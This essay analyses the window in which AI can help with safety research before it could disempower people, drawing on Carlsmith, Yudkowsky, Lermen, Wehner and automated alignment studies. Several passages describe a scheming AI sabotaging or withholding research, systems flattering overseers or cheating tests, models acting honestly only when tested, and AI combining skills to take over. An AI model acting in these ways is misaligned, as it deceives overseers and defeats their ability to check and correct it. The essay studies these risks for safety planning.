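How soon AI can overcome people's resistance matters most for some AI companies' plan to let AI systems do much of the research on keeping their successors safe. The plan needs a system that is good at this research but still unable to overpower the people running it. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls this range of ability the "sweet spot". AI in this range could radically improve safety work, if people could draw out this ability, but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. Besides alignment research, he counts as safety work making computer networks harder to break into, forecasting the risks of the next model, and helping rival governments check that both have slowed down.

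### Two thresholds and the gap between them

The sweet spot begins at *H*, the level of general ability at which AI becomes greatly useful for safety. It ends at *D*, the level at which AI could disempower people despite their precautions. If general ability rises by *v* points a year, the sweet spot's length in months is

12 × (*D* − *H*) / *v*

In the threshold model, *H* or *D* moves when a system is worse at some skill than its general ability would suggest. The table gives three cases with invented levels. In the second, the system is 10 points worse at the manipulation it would need for a takeover, because the developer neglected that skill. In the third, it is 15 points worse at safety research for the same reason.

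| Case | *H* | *D* | Length at 15 points a year | Length at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities entirely shared | 165 | 175 | 8 months | 4 months |
| Separable, manipulation neglected | 165 | 185 | 16 months | 8 months |
| Separable, safety research neglected | 180 | 175 | None | None |

On the shared-ability view, the gap between when AI can help with safety and when it can take over depends on how much harder it is to overpower people than to help them, and a developer can't change it much by choosing what to train. If skills are separable, the developer's choices can double the gap or remove it. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that *D* could come first. He also worries that AI will be able to automate capabilities research long before it can help with safety.

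In his next essay, Carlsmith gives a reason to expect *H* first. He thinks an AI system capable of escaping human control could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for its own purposes. But a system could take control first and work on that problem afterwards. His expectation is more plausible if abilities are shared, because the abilities that let a system outwit its supervisors would also help it do research. If they are separable, a system that is very good at hacking and manipulation might take over without being very good at science.

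People can also raise *D* by guarding systems better, as Barnett and Gillen's point about monitoring implies. In the first case above, precautions that raised *D* by 5 points would add four months at the slower pace. This works whichever view is right, and AI can help build the precautions.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that different companies have different limits, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. A careful company that stays inside the sweet spot for a year may gain little if a competitor's system passes *D* after three months. The commenter accepted a single scale of capability as reasonable for a simple model, though obviously too simple for real systems.

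### How faster progress shortens the sweet spot

AI that improves AI could make the sweet spot much shorter. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, combines two trends. The world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every 7 months, and better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every 8 months. Multiplying the two effects gives what researchers call effective compute, whose doubling time *τ* follows from

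1/*τ* = 1/7 + 1/8

At present rates, effective compute doubles about every 3.7 months. Suppose the period when AI can help with safety but can't yet take over spans a tenfold increase in effective compute. At present rates, that period would last about a year. If AI made methods improve twice as fast while chips arrived no faster, it would last eight and a half months. If methods improved ten times as fast, it would last only about ten weeks.

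The amount of safety research that fits into those ten weeks depends on whether AI speeds it up too. If safety research also runs ten times as fast, people get about two years' worth at today's pace. If it doesn't speed up, they get ten weeks' worth. If only safety research speeds up, the sweet spot lasts a year and holds about ten years' worth. Lermen acknowledges that slow experiments, limited data or a shortage of hardware could prevent the explosive growth his model describes, and any of these would leave more time.

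### Yudkowsky's objection to alignment research

Yudkowsky doubted that AI could help with alignment research before it could take over, because he thought the research involved two dangerous topics, AI code and human psychology. He considered a topic dangerous when solving problems in it makes harmful strategies easy to find. A system that understands people well enough to work out what they want is also well placed to mislead them. Yudkowsky called using AI to solve alignment a chicken-and-egg problem, since an AI that people could trust with the work would already have to be aligned. He also expected there to be little time for the work. In his best case, only a few organisations would have general AI for between three months and two years before it spread to too many others.

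Ngo replied that useful help might require much less capability. He had in mind systems a little above human level that answer questions and do research, and he suggested two ways they could help without solving alignment. They could help monitor every advanced AI project, so that the United States and China could cooperate without each suspecting the other of racing in secret. Or they could produce arguments and demonstrations that convinced world leaders of the danger and led them to slow development. Yudkowsky thought that the monitoring was politically unrealistic and that, if it were possible, people could start it without AI. He equated the second proposal with superhuman manipulation, which he called "just about the worst domain to try to align".

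Yudkowsky's objection seems hasty, because a demonstration that other researchers can repeat convinces people by its results. An AI that produced one would need to be good at experiments more than at manipulation. The objection is stronger against a system whose arguments nobody can check.

Carlsmith is closer to Ngo. He argues that a very large number of modest contributions, from many people and systems, could make the world much safer even if none were decisive. He grants that alignment research involves more dangerous topics, including psychology, game theory and computer security, than narrower sciences do. But models trained on internet text have already been exposed to these topics, and avoiding that would require very different pretraining. He therefore thinks the extra risk is worth taking, although the research would make a system work on these topics much more than it otherwise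 would.

People who reject the plan need another source of progress. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders thought in early 2024 that humanity should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced people. That would probably take a long time and so require a long pause in AI development.

### How the plan can fail in a favourable order

Even if *H* comes well before *D*, developers may not get the research they need. Carlsmith describes several ways a company could fail to get excellent alignment research from a system capable of it. The system might be scheming (secretly seeking power) and sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of good work to train on and few experts to judge new work. The company might also neglect the tedious job of building tools for the system, start too late, or devote too little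 computing power to the research.

He gives most attention to the difficulty of judging the results. A system that people reward for research they like may learn to flatter their opinions or cheat on their tests. Research is easiest to judge when it aims to improve a measurement, such as how often a model deceives its users. Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge, but scientists have done it fairly well for centuries because experiments and mathematics settle many disputes. Conceptual research, such as a safety plan that nobody can test before relying on it, is the hardest because people can only think and argue about it, and they often go on disagreeing, as they do in philosophy.

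Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the experimental part. He hopes that automated experimenters could then test thousands of ways of checking AI research and so make the conceptual part easier to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how such a programme could go wrong without any sabotage. The research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. This would be worse than knowingly failing to find a solution, because everyone would then be confident in a system that isn't safe.

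Adding reviewers helps less with such errors than one might expect. Suppose an AI reviewer misses a certain kind of mistake 30 per cent of the time. Ten reviewers who erred independently would all miss it about six times in a million, but ten copies of one model with the same blind spot would still all miss it 30 per cent of the time. People couldn't make up for this by reading everything themselves. Lermen estimates that ten thousand AI researchers would write about a trillion tokens a day, roughly ten thousand times what a thousand people could read working full-time.

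### Which research speeds up first

In January 2026 Jan Wehner published a forecast of the order in which AI will speed up different areas of AI research tenfold. He chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and rated each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 is the most favourable to automation. The ratings combine his own judgement with those of three chatbots, and his own judgement counts for more. The table shows the weight he gave each factor and the average rating for each group of areas.

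| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Needs labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Needs engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Existing papers and code to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

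Four areas of capabilities research scored highest: agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model act on its own (7.35); making training and use more efficient (7.09); generating training data (6.22); and improving the later stages of training (6.21). Three areas of safety research came next: tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93), methods for getting useful work from untrustworthy AI (5.78), and the study of what happens inside models (5.53). Better pretraining methods scored only 5.37 because testing them takes so much computing power. Methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors (4.76) and alignment theory (4.04) scored lowest. Wehner concluded that most capabilities research will become ten times as fast before most safety research does.

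The average score was 6.45 for capabilities research and 5.21 for safety research, a difference of 1.24. Clearer feedback in capabilities research accounts for 1.18 of this. The other factors nearly cancel out, because safety research scores higher for needing less computing power but lower on almost all the rest. If safety researchers had equally clear feedback, their average would rise to 6.39, so by Wehner's scores the order depends largely on how well people can measure success at safety.

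Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and calls his weights very uncertain. His scores measure how suitable each area is for automation, so a one-point difference could mean a delay of a month or three years. One reader argued that capabilities research will get slower to test, because it takes at least a week to find out how well an agent does a week's work, while many safety experiments will stay short. Wehner also allows that a broad advance in AI could speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time. The shared-ability view predicts this, provided that people can recognise good safety research when a system produces it.

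### What Anthropic's automated researchers did

AI has already done well at safety research with clear feedback. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports that agents running on Claude reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them and revised them. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen, in simulated conversations with a hostile user, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, while largely preserving the models' general capabilities.

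The researchers also gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and the people closed 20 per cent. If the original model had deceived people in 40 per cent of cases, the agents' method would have cut the rate to 6 per cent and the people's method to 32 per cent. The agents could test and revise their methods repeatedly, while the people had only one attempt, so the results aren't directly comparable. Starting from the people's ideas did not improve the agents' results.

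Earlier work supports the same conclusion. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that agents had outperformed people on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This problem is closer to the hard part of alignment, because people will be the weaker supervisors if AI surpasses them. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) relates the project to the question of whether models can help alignment research as much as they help develop their successors.

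All these projects had a score to improve, so they are the kind of research that Carlsmith considers easiest to judge. A later version of the August study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Researchers can't build a benchmark for a failure that nobody has thought of. Deception is also hard to measure, because a model that recognises tests could learn to be honest only during tests. Testing a method on an unseen benchmark shows that it works beyond the benchmarks it was built for, but a model may still recognise the new benchmark as a test.

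The agents didn't have to decide which problems matter or whether a safety plan is sound. Experts rejected the agents' findings on the more open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues had set a month earlier. *H* is therefore better understood as several levels, one for each kind of safety work. By August 2026 AI had reached the level for reducing some failures that people can already measure. There is no comparable evidence that it had reached the level for conceptual research, which Carlsmith expects safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to require.

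### Ways to change the order

If Wehner is right about feedback, the obvious remedy is better tests of safety work. Researchers can plant a hidden flaw in a model and score automated researchers on whether they find and repair it, or have one AI try to slip harmful code past another. Such tests still work if abilities are shared, because a system that is excellent at capabilities research would then be close to excellent at safety research, and a good test would help bring out that ability. However, methods for judging hard-to-score research will also help developers build more capable models. Carlsmith finds this partly reassuring, since companies have a strong commercial reason to invent such methods, but it means that safety research may gain no lasting advantage from them.

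Companies could also give safety researchers earlier access to new models. Wehner suggests that a company might use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities, and commit a fixed share of its computing power to automated safety work. This works on either view because it changes only how people use the model, not its abilities. If the model makes safety research ten times as fast, researchers could do as much in that month as in ten months at today's pace. But the company needs a lead of at least a month over its competitors, and the head start is dangerous if the model has already passed *D*.

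Withholding specific training depends much more on skills being separable. If manipulation comes with general ability, a developer gains little time by not training for it. Filtering hazardous biology out of training data kept small models ignorant of particular facts, but related material can bring a dangerous skill back. Lermen cites an experiment in which open models trained on a safeguarded model's answers about chemistry also became better at dangerous chemistry. Withholding skill at AI research would slow the development of more capable systems, but it would also hinder safety work, because alignment researchers need to train models and run experiments on them.

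Slowing down helps on both views, and halving the pace of progress doubles the length of the sweet spot. If abilities are shared, though, people can't slow only the dangerous ones. Carlsmith argues that if people can pause only for a limited time, they should do it inside the sweet spot, when AI can make the best use of the extra months. He acknowledges, however, that earlier pauses might make later ones easier by giving governments and companies practice, and that people have good reason to distrust a developer who races ahead and promises to slow down at the last moment. Waiting is riskier if abilities are shared, because *D* may then come only a few months after *H*.

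### What one crossing implies for the others

AI companies set separate safety thresholds for hacking, biology and automated AI research. If abilities are shared across these domains, a surprise in one should change what people expect in the others. Suppose a developer's forecast errors for a new model have a standard deviation of 6 points for general ability and 4 points for the part specific to each domain. The developer expects the model to fall 5 points short of the biology threshold, which leaves a 24 per cent chance that the model has crossed it. Testers then find that the model is 10 points better at hacking than expected.

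On average, general ability accounts for 6² / (6² + 4²), or about 69 per cent, of such a surprise. The developer should therefore raise its estimate for biology by 6.9 points, which raises the chance that the model has crossed the biology threshold from 24 to 64 per cent. If the two abilities were entirely separate, the hacking result would not change that chance.

A company whose model crosses one threshold should therefore test the other domains promptly, even if it had planned to test them months later. If a good test takes a long time, as laboratory trials in biology do, the company could apply the stronger safeguards while it waits. It should also find out why the model did so well. If it had just trained the model heavily on hacking, more of the unexpected improvement is specific to hacking, and the company should raise its estimate for biology by less.

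Tests of dangerous capabilities can't by themselves show whether a company is in the sweet spot, because they don't measure how useful the model is for safety research. That requires separate tests, including some that experts judge without a simple score. *D* also may not coincide with the threshold in any one domain. A model below the top level in hacking, persuasion and planning could still be able to take over by combining them, so testers also need long exercises in which a model must use all three against people trying to stop it.
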